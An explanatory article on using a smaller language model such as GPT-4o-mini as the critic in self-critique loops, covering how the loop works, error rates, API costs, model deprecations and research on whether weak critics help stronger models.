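# Using a smaller model such as GPT-4o-mini as the critic in a self-critique loop

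## How a self-critique loop works and who can be the critic

In a self-critique loop, a large language model answers a question, receives written comments on its answer, and then revises the answer. Developers use the loop to get better output from a model without retraining it, and evaluators use it to measure how much a model's answers improve after criticism. The model under evaluation, which writes both the answer and the revision, is called the *subject*, and the model that writes the comments is called the *critic*. Originally one model filled both roles. Evaluators now often use a smaller, cheaper model as the critic, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the choice of critic affects what the loop measures.

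### From question to revision

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used sums of six-digit numbers as one of the test tasks in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One of those sums shows how the loop works. The last row adds the revision that the comment calls for.

| Call | Model | Text it receives | Text it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Subject | 505,579 + 900,050 | 1,505,629 |
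| Critique | Critic | The sum; the answer 1,505,629; a request to point out a flaw | The sixth digit from the right should be 4 |
| Revision | Subject | The sum; the answer 1,505,629; the critic's comment; a request for a better answer | 1,405,629 |

None of the text given to the models contains the correct total, so the critic has to find the wrong digit unaided. The evaluator uses the total only afterwards, to score the first answer and the revision.

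Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the procedure as a loop that can run several times. Let M be the model, x the question, y₀ the first answer and fₜ the comments on answer yₜ. Leaving out the instructions that accompany each call, the steps are:

- y₀ = M(x)
- fₜ = M(x, yₜ)
- yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The loop stops when the comments contain a stop signal or after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in their experiments. To use a smaller critic K, an evaluator changes only the middle line, to fₜ = K(x, yₜ). K then affects the result only through the text of its comments.

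Three groups developed the idea within about a year. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a single model to answer, criticise and revise, chiefly so that its comments would help people check its work. People who had the comments found about 50% more flaws. Later in 2022, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise its own harmful replies against written principles and rewrite them, then used the rewrites as training data. Madaan and colleagues used only prompts, with no training.

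Their loop raised scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, but on mathematics GPT-4 only went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the critique, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. This shows that the model could correct some errors once it was told about them, which is the critic's job.

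### Whose result it is

"Self-critique" is a loose term when another model writes the comments. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), distinguishes whether a model can correct itself using its own capabilities from whether it can do so with external information. A second model counts as external information. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, repeats the survey's caution that having one model correct another doesn't test whether a model can improve its own answers.

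The measured gain from self-critique can depend on which model is the critic. In a pilot experiment reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems once, then gave the same solutions to three critics. Gemini got 52 answers right without critique, 58 with itself as critic, 64 with OpenAI's mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and 52 with Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Only the rise to 64 is statistically significant. An evaluator who used only gpt-oss-20b would have reported that Gemini gains 12 points from "self-critique", and one who used only Llama would have reported no gain, though both results belong to a pair of models rather than to Gemini alone.

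The critic can be the subject itself, a smaller model from the same family (as when GPT-4o-mini comments on answers by GPT-4o), a small model from another family, or a model from another family that is about as strong as the subject. Song tried the last two, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to review text by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. "Family" here means a product line, but researchers define families differently. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which compares checking by the same model, within a family and across families, counts a base model and its further-trained version as two families.

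The four options differ in both the critic's capability and its relation to the model being critiqued, so a difference between two critics rarely has a single explanation. For example, GPT-5.4 is stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it is also newer and comes from a different developer. Neither Song nor Tanveer tried a smaller critic from the same family as the model being critiqued, as GPT-4o-mini would be for GPT-4o.

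The critic does not have to be a language model. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists critique by tools, such as a test suite or a calculator, alongside critique by the same model or another one. For the sum above, a calculator would be a better critic than any model on the list.

### Critics, judges and verifiers

Much of the evidence about models that check other models concerns judges and verifiers. A *judge* scores answers or picks the better of two, and a *verifier* accepts an answer as correct or rejects it. Unlike a critic, neither writes comments for a revision.

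Papers use these names inconsistently, so it is safer to classify a model by what it received and returned than by what the paper calls it. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) calls GPT-5 a "critic", but the model receives the reference answer and returns true or false, which makes it a verifier. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) uses a "judge" that returns a preference for keeping or revising the draft, a confidence score and a description of the error. All three go to the model that revises, so the judge is a critic. Tanveer's reviewers gave both a verdict and a written critique, so they were both verifiers and critics.

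Judges, verifiers and critics have to do different things. A judge can pick the better of two answers even when both are wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) distinguishes its own task from judging because judges target quality and preference rather than the correctness of a single answer. A verifier has to determine whether an answer is correct, but it can reject the sum above without identifying the wrong digit. A critic has to give feedback the subject can use. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific comments with generic ones, the score fell from 43.2 to 31.2 on rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment, but only from 27.5 to 26.0 on speeding up program code.

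Saunders and colleagues compared how well models distinguish flawed answers from sound ones with how well they describe the flaws. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew. Success at verifying answers is therefore weak evidence that a model will write useful critiques, but failure is stronger evidence that it won't, because a model that cannot recognise a wrong answer has little basis for criticising it.

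### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a critic detects errors:

- miss rate = wrong answers without an objection ÷ all wrong answers
- false-alarm rate = correct answers with an objection ÷ all correct answers

Both are necessary. A critic that objects to everything has a miss rate of zero, and one that objects to nothing never raises a false alarm. In Tanveer's pilot 48 of the first answers were wrong and 52 correct, which gives these figures:

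| Critic | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject itself | 15% (7 of 48) | 35% (18 of 52) | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% (21 of 48) | 2% (1 of 52) | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% (46 of 48) | 0% (0 of 52) | 52 |

The critic that caught the most errors did not produce the best final answers. The miss rate of gpt-oss-20b is probably too high, if anything, because a usage limit cut off 16% of its reviews and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. The two rates also don't determine the final answers, because the subject may ignore a comment. When Gemini objected to 18 of its own correct answers, it kept 15 and changed the other three to wrong ones. A subject that followed more of the same critic's objections would have made more correct answers wrong.

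A given false-alarm rate does more harm when the subject is right more often. The rates in the table may not carry over to a subject that gets 90 of 100 problems right, but if they did, the critic in the first row would object to about nine of the ten wrong answers and 31 of the 90 correct ones. Nearly four in five of its objections would then be mistaken, compared with about one in four for gpt-oss-20b. Anyone using a small critic with a strong subject is in roughly this position, and has at least as much reason to worry about false alarms as about misses.

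### What "independent" can mean

People who ask for an independent critic may want any of three things, and a critic can have one without the others.

Someone building a loop may want a critic that has not seen the drafts, reasoning or conversation that led to the answer. This depends on how the critic is called. Bai and colleagues requested the critique in the same conversation, so their critic saw everything. A fresh call can instead contain only the question and the answer, or the answer alone. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a critic given only the answer, using Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 texts and programs with 150 planted errors. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session and 27.1% for a single review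 there. The advantage over a single review was too small to be statistically significant. Song first claimed a clearer advantage, but narrowed the claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified.

Other evidence suggests that the setting matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that when models could correct an error that came from outside, they failed to correct the same error in their own output 64.5% of the time on average. The models were open-weight and not trained for extended reasoning, so the figure may not hold for current flagships. Seeing the author's working can also lead a critic to adopt it. In the transcripts behind *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics that wrongly endorsed an answer had adopted the author's framing of the problem in 85–100% of cases, while critics that reached a correct verdict had nearly always worked the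 problem out afresh.

People may also want a second thing, a critic that makes different mistakes. A fresh call to the same model can't guarantee this. If subject and critic both slip at the same digit of the sum, the critic will recompute 1,505,629 and raise no objection. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that correction gets worse when the source of the critique shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. A different model may not help either, since Song notes that using another developer's model guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors.

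Finally, they may want a critic that does not favour the model that wrote the answer. A critic might be able to detect an error but still accept the answer because the text resembles its own. This leniency is different from making the same mistakes as the writer, and using one model for both roles does not necessarily produce it. In Tanveer's study, a model reviewing its own answers rejected more than a third of the correct ones.

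Sending GPT-4o's final answers to GPT-4o-mini in a fresh call keeps the critic from seeing the earlier conversation. It is still unclear whether the two models make similar mistakes and whether GPT-4o-mini is lenient towards GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o-mini and its replacements

OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini on July 18, 2024 as its cheapest capable small model. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), reports a score of 82.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 77.9% for Google's Gemini Flash and 73.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku. This was a strong score for a small model at the time, but a critic has to find faults in answers, which MMLU doesn't test.

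Evaluators use GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's programming interface (API) as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, a *snapshot*, or dated, fixed version, of the model. As of November 2026, OpenAI lists this snapshot as deprecated, meaning that it still accepts requests but has a shutdown date, January 14, 2027. OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, released on September 22, 2026. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Luna as a lower-tier model, below the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol and the flagship GPT-6 Astra. Luna may rank a step below where GPT-4o-mini did. According to *GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI's documentation for Luna's predecessor, the Luna tier roughly matches the earlier "nano" models, which ranked below the "mini" ones. For GPT-5 mini, which shuts down on December 11, 2026, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra instead.

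OpenAI names GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o-mini and the two listed GPT-4o snapshots, which all retire on the same day. An evaluator who runs GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini as its critic and follows both recommendations will end up with a model criticising itself. Even a more careful replacement changes the pair, and therefore what the score means. On the standard API, evaluators can run the old and new critics on the same set of answers only until January 14.

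## What a smaller critic saves

A smaller critic makes only one of the loop's three calls cheaper. The subject still writes the answer and the revision at its own price, so the percentage saved on a whole round is much smaller than the percentage difference between the two models' prices.

### The cost of one round

Developers charge for API use by the *token*, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). This gives:

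- cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price
- cost of a round = cost of the answer + cost of the critique + cost of the revision

Suppose the subject is Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it in November 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 and $0.60. Suppose also that the question has 500 tokens and the answer has 800. The critic reads both, along with 200 tokens of instructions, and writes a 300-token comment. The subject then reads the question, the answer and the comment, and writes a new 800-token answer.

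| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost with Opus 5.5 as its own critic | Cost with GPT-4o-mini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 500 | 800 | $0.0180 | $0.0180 |
| Critique | 1,500 | 300 | $0.0120 | $0.0004 |
| Revision | 1,600 | 800 | $0.0224 | $0.0224 |
| Whole round | 3,600 | 1,900 | $0.0524 | $0.0408 |

Using a smaller critic makes the critique 97% cheaper but the whole round only 22% cheaper, because the critique is 23% of the bill. The switch saves $11.60 over 1,000 questions, which hardly matters to someone running a benchmark once, but a company that runs a million rounds saves $11,600.

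The percentage saved barely depends on the subject's price. With the same token counts, GPT-4o-mini saves 23% of the cost of a round whether the subject is GPT-4o ($2.50 and $10) or GPT-6 Astra ($10 and $50). The lengths of the texts matter more, and the same answer may be more or fewer tokens for a critic from another developer, because developers split text into tokens differently.

### How the set-up changes the saving

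The next table applies the same prices and text lengths to other set-ups.

| Set-up | Opus 5.5 as its own critic | GPT-4o-mini as critic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of stored answers, no revision | $0.0120 | $0.0004 | 97% |
| Answer and critique, no revision | $0.0300 | $0.0184 | 39% |
| Two rounds, the second revision reading all earlier text | $0.0912 | $0.0680 | 25% |
| Five critiques, then one revision that reads them all | $0.1052 | $0.0472 | 55% |
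| One round, every call at batch prices | $0.0262 | $0.0204 | 22% |

A small critic saves the most money when critique makes up most of the work, as when an evaluator collects several comments on each answer or tests critics on existing answers. Caching reduces the saving in the first case. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and, for Opus 5.5, only 5% of the input price to read it. If four of the five critique calls read the stored prompt, using Opus as its own critic costs about $0.084, and the saving from a smaller critic falls to 44%.

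Batch processing, which returns results later, halves the token prices of both models, so the small critic still saves the same percentage. But Opus criticising itself at batch prices costs $0.0262, less than the $0.0408 for Opus and GPT-4o-mini at standard prices. An evaluator who can wait for results therefore saves more by batching than by changing the critic, and does not have to check whether the new critic is good enough.

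The drawback is time, since the answer must be finished before the critique can start, and the critique before the revision. OpenAI also offers background processing for some newer models, at a 30% discount from the standard price for completion within two hours and a 40% discount for completion within eight. Running the three stages in sequence could take up to six hours at the 30% discount and 24 hours at the 40% discount.

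### Current small models and reasoning tokens

GPT-4o-mini is no longer the cheapest choice. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its recommended replacement, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from the same family as Opus. With either one, the critique would cost $0.0003 and the round $0.0407, a hundredth of a cent less than with GPT-4o-mini. Haiku costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, but this affects only critiques of very long documents.

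Small models' prices can change abruptly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 and $1.20. That cut would have raised the saving per round in the example from about 17% to 22%.

Nearly all small critics cost very little compared with the subject, so there is little reason to choose among them by price. A mid-priced critic such as GPT-6.1 Terra is also affordable. At OpenAI's enterprise prices of $1 and $5, a Terra critique costs $0.0030, and the evaluator still saves more than three-quarters as much as with GPT-4o-mini. If Terra finds noticeably more errors, it is probably worth the extra quarter of a cent per question.

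These figures assume that the critic writes only its 300-token comment. Many newer small models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, can produce reasoning tokens first, and these count as output. According to OpenAI's enterprise rate card, higher reasoning effort can increase the number of tokens but doesn't change the price per token. If GPT-5.6 Luna produces 3,000 reasoning tokens for a critique, the critique's cost rises from $0.0007 to $0.0043 and the saving on the round falls from 22% to 15%. The saving reaches zero at about 9,450 reasoning tokens.

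The same applies when the subject acts as critic. For Opus, 600 reasoning tokens cost $0.012, as much as the whole critique in the example. Evaluators should therefore compare critics by the tokens billed in a trial run, not by list prices alone.

### Revising only after an objection

Some loops run the revision only if the critic objects. If the critic objects to a share p of the answers, the average cost per question is:

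cost = answer + critique + p × revision

GPT-4o-mini saves $0.0116 on each critique, which is about 52% of the $0.0224 cost of a revision. The saving therefore disappears once the small critic objects about 52 percentage points more often than Opus would. For instance, if Opus objected to 40% of its own answers, GPT-4o-mini would have to object to about 92% to cost as much. With a strong subject, most of the extra objections would be false alarms, and each would add the cost of revising a correct answer.

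A critic that objects less often makes the loop cheaper, whether or not the answers are right. In Tanveer's pilot, Gemini objected to 59 of its 100 answers and the small Llama model to two. At the prices in the example, a self-critic with Gemini's objection rate would cost $0.0432 per question, and GPT-4o-mini with Llama's rate would cost $0.0189, or 56% less. But Llama objected so rarely because it missed nearly all the wrong answers. An unusually large saving may therefore mean that the critic is missing errors.

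### More answers for the same money

An evaluator could also drop the critique and spend the money on more answers to the same question. In the example, a round costs as much as 2.9 answers when Opus criticises itself and 2.3 answers when GPT-4o-mini is the critic. Opus could write two answers and GPT-4o-mini could pick the better one for $0.0364, which is less than the loop with GPT-4o-mini costs. With three or more answers, the evaluator can take the most common result and needs no second model.

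Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that their larger models could use their own critiques to improve summaries. But a second attempt without any critique might also have been better than the first, especially with a way to choose between the two. Comparing a revision only with the first draft doesn't test this alternative.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared refinement with resampling on five sets of mathematics problems, using four open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that additional samples soon repeat one another. They grouped solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by similarity of meaning. Two samples fell into about 1.2 groups on average, and 32 samples fell into only about 2.5.

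Their method starts with eight solutions to a problem. Over four rounds the model continues or rewrites each solution, criticises it and corrects it, and the most common final answer wins. The main baseline takes the most common answer among eight unrefined solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the scores were:

| Model | Vote among eight samples | Refinement without critique | Refinement with critique |
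|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The refined answers were clearly better for the weaker model, but they also took far more computation. As described, refinement needs 104 model calls per problem (eight first attempts, then three calls for each of eight solutions in each of four rounds), while the baseline needs eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of samples fixed, not the computation, so the two methods were not compared at equal computation. A vote among 104 samples might have closed part of the gap, though their finding about repetition suggests it would not have closed all of it.

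The middle column matters more for the choice of critic. Of the 28.6 points that the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained, 26.2 remained when the researchers removed the critique but kept the rewriting and correcting. They interpret the 2.4-point difference as evidence that critique provides useful feedback and doesn't just add tokens. Their test can't separate these two effects, because removing the critique also removed 32 calls per problem.

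Paying for more rounds didn't reliably help either. With eight samples, the smaller model's score on another competition set, AMC, rose from 25.0% after two rounds to 32.5% after four, then fell to 27.5% after five. One model played every role in these experiments, so they don't show what a cheaper separate critic would add, and the results may not hold for current flagship models.

Evaluators can run the equal-budget comparison on their own task by recording the loop's cost per question, generating as many independent answers as that amount pays for, and scoring both sets. If the independent answers score as well as the loop's, the critic is unnecessary, however little it costs.

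### Speed and rate limits

Small models usually write faster than large ones, but the critique is a short part of the round. In the example, the critique is 300 of the 1,900 tokens written. If time is proportional to tokens written, even a critic that responded instantly would shorten the round by only 16%.

A reasoning critic can easily make the loop take longer. With 3,000 reasoning tokens, the critic would write more than the subject does in both of its calls. In *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer complained that GPT-5 mini was too slow and asked for a fast tier without reasoning. This is a single anecdote, but slowness is a real risk in replacing GPT-4o-mini, which writes its comment without reasoning first.

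Both developers sell faster processing. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-4o-mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, which adds less than a twentieth of a cent to each critique. But most of the waiting is for the subject, Opus 5.5, and Anthropic charges double for up to 2.5 times its output speed. The batch discount can't be used with this mode.

A separate critic helps more when the evaluator is constrained by a *rate limit*, a cap on how much a customer can send to a model in a given time. The critique is one of three calls and uses about a third of the tokens (1,800 of 5,500). Moving it to another developer's model lets the subject handle about 50% more questions under the same limit. The critic then has its own limit, which can affect results as well as speed, as the cut-off reviews in Tanveer's pilot show.

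### When the developer withdraws the critic

A study that depends on a commercial critic can be repeated exactly only while the developer offers the same snapshot. OpenAI's own list gives December 11 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, but a customer quoting the company's notice in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its forum, gives December 10, so it is safer to finish any runs before December 10.

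The customer also asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working. Another user replied that it only points to the dated snapshot, and OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both names. The recommended replacement at the time was GPT-5.4 mini, which cost $0.75 and $4.50, compared with $0.25 and $2.00 for GPT-5 mini. The customer ran large volumes of classification and expected costs to rise significantly. In a self-critique loop, switching to either GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-6.1 Terra, the current recommendation, would make the critique about two and a half to three times as expensive but add at most 5% to the cost of the whole round.

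Repeating the work costs more than the change in price. Suppose an evaluator has run 1,000 questions with GPT-4o-mini as critic and has to replace it with GPT-6 Luna. If the evaluator kept Opus's first answers, new critiques cost $0.30 and new revisions cost $22.40. If those answers are lost, or the subject's snapshot is gone too, rerunning the whole study costs another $40.70. People must also repeat any checking of the critiques by hand, which is likely to cost far more than the tokens.

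Comparing the critics while both are available is much cheaper. Having GPT-4o-mini and Luna each comment once on the 1,000 stored answers costs about $0.71 and shows how often they object to the same answers. Without this comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether a later change in scores comes from the subject or the critic.

Evaluators can have little time to make such a comparison. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave six months for GPT-5 mini, but it announced GPT-4o-mini's shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months in advance. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but for most evaluators it's more practical to save every answer, critique and revision from the start.

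## Checking that a weaker model can criticise a stronger one

A cheap critic is worth using only if its comments lead the stronger model to correct more answers than it spoils. A critic that can't answer the questions itself may still achieve this, but there is no guarantee. Evaluators can check this with a few hundred questions before they pay for a full run.

### When checking is easier than answering

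A model has to get every step right to write a correct answer, but it only has to find a mistake to criticise a wrong one, and some mistakes are visible without solving the problem. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A critic could also reject the wrong total in the six-digit sum by rounding, since 506,000 plus 900,000 is about 1.4 million, not 1.5 million.

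This advantage shrinks when checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Suppose the subject has to pick which of four enzymes catalyses a reaction, and it names the wrong one in a fluent paragraph. Nothing in the paragraph reveals the mistake, so the critic has to recall the right enzyme to catch it. A smaller model usually stores fewer facts, so on questions like this it may accept the error or raise an irrelevant objection.

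In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Phi-4-mini comment on answers by Phi-4, a model from the same family with almost four times as many parameters. After one revision, Phi-4's score on IFEval, which tests whether a response follows checkable instructions such as a length limit, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

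### The net effect of a round

The gain from a round is the share of answers that the subject repairs minus the share that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × d × r − a × f × s

- a = the subject's accuracy before criticism
- d = the share of wrong answers to which the critic objects (1 − miss rate)
- r = the share of those wrong answers that the subject repairs
- f = the critic's false-alarm rate
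- s = the share of those right answers that the subject spoils

Suppose the subject answers 80% of questions correctly. The critic objects to 40% of the wrong answers, and the subject corrects half of those, which adds 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.0 percentage points. The critic also objects to 10% of the right answers, and the subject changes 30% of those to wrong answers, which subtracts 80 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.4 points. The round therefore raises accuracy by 1.6 points. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

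| Subject's accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Points repaired | Points spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 4.0 | 2.4 | +1.6 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | 8.0 | 1.8 | +6.2 |
| 90% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 |

When the subject is 80% accurate, the critic has to catch at least 24% of the errors for the round to break even. A critic that catches 40% makes the results worse once the subject's accuracy passes about 87%. In practice the limit may be lower, because the errors a stronger subject still makes are probably harder to find.

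The shares in this example are illustrative. The totals in Tanveer's pilot imply that Gemini, acting as its own critic, corrected 9 of the 41 wrong answers it objected to (22%) and made 3 of the 18 right ones wrong (17%). The formula also assumes that the subject changes an answer only after an objection. If the loop always asks for a revision, the subject may change answers the critic accepted.

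### Small critics with stronger subjects

Jin and colleagues also tried a pair of Qwen3 models that both reasoned at length before answering. In each of their tests, the critic came from the same model family as the subject.

| Subject | Critic | Test | First answer | After critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% |
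| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.67% | 75.00% |

On the 60 problems from two years of AIME, the subject went from 43 right answers to 45, which could easily be chance. The result is still the most striking, because Qwen3-1.7B scored only 40.00% when it answered the problems itself.

Each revised answer also took two calls to the stronger model, while a direct answer took one. Jin and colleagues report how often at least one of several attempts was right, so eight revised answers can be compared with 16 direct ones, which use the same number of calls to the stronger model. On IFEval the revised answers did much better (88.1% against 77.8%), but on AIME they did slightly worse (85.0% against 86.7%).

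On GPQA Diamond, the revised answers scored higher, at 86.4% against 83.8%. But this measure favours critique on multiple-choice questions, because anything that makes the subject switch between four options raises the chance that one of its attempts is right. For an evaluator who will use a single revised answer, the 1.5-point gain in the table is a better guide.

Jin and colleagues also tested misleading critiques. Where they could, they took a critique that had led the subject from a right answer to a wrong one, and reused it for the subject's other answers to the same question. These are the shares of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts:

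| Test | No critique | Ordinary critiques | Misleading critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8% | 77.3% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 72.3% | 84.6% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, the subject did worse with misleading critiques than with no critique. On IFEval, it kept three-quarters of the gain even when the critiques were misleading. This suggests that much of the gain came from having a second attempt at the instructions, whatever the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues did not test this directly by having the subject revise without a critique.

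A second attempt can fix many flawed responses even without feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model that tried to improve flawed responses resolved the problem in 70% of naturalistic cases without feedback and 89% with it. A small model resolved 26% without feedback and 53% with it. Crediting feedback with all of the large model's repairs would overstate its contribution more than fourfold, because feedback added only 19 percentage points.

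In the second half of their study, Jin and colleagues train the stronger model on the weaker model's critiques, after discarding any that did not lead to a correct revision. This filter requires the answer key, so an evaluator can't use it to remove misleading comments from a live loop without giving the model being tested outside help.

### How accurately small models find errors

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to comment on each step of its own mathematical reasoning. They had no human labels showing which steps were right, so they relied on GPT-5 mini's verdicts. To check GPT-5 mini as a verifier, they compared its verdicts on final answers with the known results, and the two agreed about 90% of the time.

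Agreement with the answer key can be misleading on its own when most answers are right. An early version of the small model agreed with the key on 92% of the MATH-500 answers it judged because it accepted nearly all of them, but it missed 224 of the 242 wrong ones.

A second check is more informative because it separates the two kinds of error. Xu, Lan and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with Claude Opus 4.7 on more than 60,000 reasoning steps from AIME 2024 problems. GPT-5 mini accepted 88.3% of the steps that Claude accepted and rejected 86.4% of the steps that Claude rejected. The harmonic mean of these two figures is 87.3%, which the paper calls F1. (Song's F1 combined different quantities, so the two scores are not comparable.)

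If Claude was always right, GPT-5 mini missed about 14% of the errors and flagged about 12% of the correct steps as wrong. The paper says GPT-5 mini almost never missed an error that Claude flagged, which is hard to reconcile with a 14% miss rate. GPT-5 mini called 19.2% of the steps wrong, compared with Claude's 10.1%, and by Claude's standard more than half of its objections were false alarms.

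With these two rates, the 80% subject in the earlier example would gain 5.8 points. But GPT-5 mini is far stronger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose work it checked, and it would probably miss more of a flagship model's mistakes. The check is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 mini can verify simple models' mathematics, but weak evidence that it could criticise GPT-6 Astra.

A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee a useful comment. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people rate critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that scores a critique by its verdict alone. The raters judged about a third of the critiques with a correct verdict to be of low quality.

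Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, compared critiques written by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but used them as training data instead of in a self-critique loop. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to reproduce each critic's comments, then tested how well it solved problems. The model averaged 57.1% over six benchmarks after training on GPT-4o's critiques, 52.0% after training on GPT-4o-mini's, and 40.4% after training on solutions that GPT-4o had approved.

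GPT-4o-mini's critiques were therefore useful but clearly worse. Even GPT-4o was unreliable. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of its critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%. Training on thousands of good critiques can average out some bad ones, but in a self-critique loop each bad comment feeds directly into the revision of the answer it concerns.

### Self-critique compared with direct answers

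In the main experiment of *RealCritic*, Tang and colleagues compared six models' direct answers with their answers after self-critique, on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. GPT-4o's average score fell by 4.6 points after self-critique. Only OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved, with an average gain of 3.3 points.

GPT-4o's score fell most on the two tests that depend heavily on specialist knowledge, by 10.0 points on GPQA and 17.4 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. On the other six tests, its score changed by between −3.0 and +0.8 points. The scores of all six models fell on both knowledge-heavy tests, as one would expect if checking those answers takes the same knowledge as giving them.

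The whole gain for o1-mini comes from two tests, College Math and the ARC science test, on which its direct scores were oddly low. Its direct score on College Math was 20.1%, while every other model scored at least 40%. Over the other six tests, o1-mini lost 2.9 points on average, so the advantage of reasoning models in this experiment may partly reflect a problem with the direct scores.

Tang and colleagues also gave each model solutions written by other models, half of them right and half wrong. GPT-4o raised the share of right answers from 50% to 55.1%. But GPT-4o scored 58.6% when it answered the questions directly, so seeing another model's solution didn't help it find the right answer. The same model wrote both the critique and the correction, so the scores don't measure the quality of the critiques alone.

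The models in *RealCritic* date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Gemini's gain from self-critique in Tanveer's 2026 pilot suggests this, but the gain was not statistically significant.

### When the subject ignores a critique or gives way to it

Even an excellent critic does not help if the subject ignores its feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct answers and, where available, full solutions. GPT-4.1 mini then commented on wrong answers by Llama and Claude models without revealing the correct answer. Each subject could try a question up to ten times.

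The subjects improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best ones scored 15–25% lower on AIME, and 3–8% lower on GPQA, than they would have if they had used the feedback fully. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to an option after being told it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues then had a model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds. Depending on the test, 63–100% of these errors were failures to use clear and accurate feedback. The researchers found no link between a subject's confidence in its first answer and its resistance to feedback.

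Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's detailed comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini because, in their trials, its feedback was about as good as the more expensive Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A small model can apparently explain an error well once it has the answer key, so its main weakness as a critic may be finding the error.

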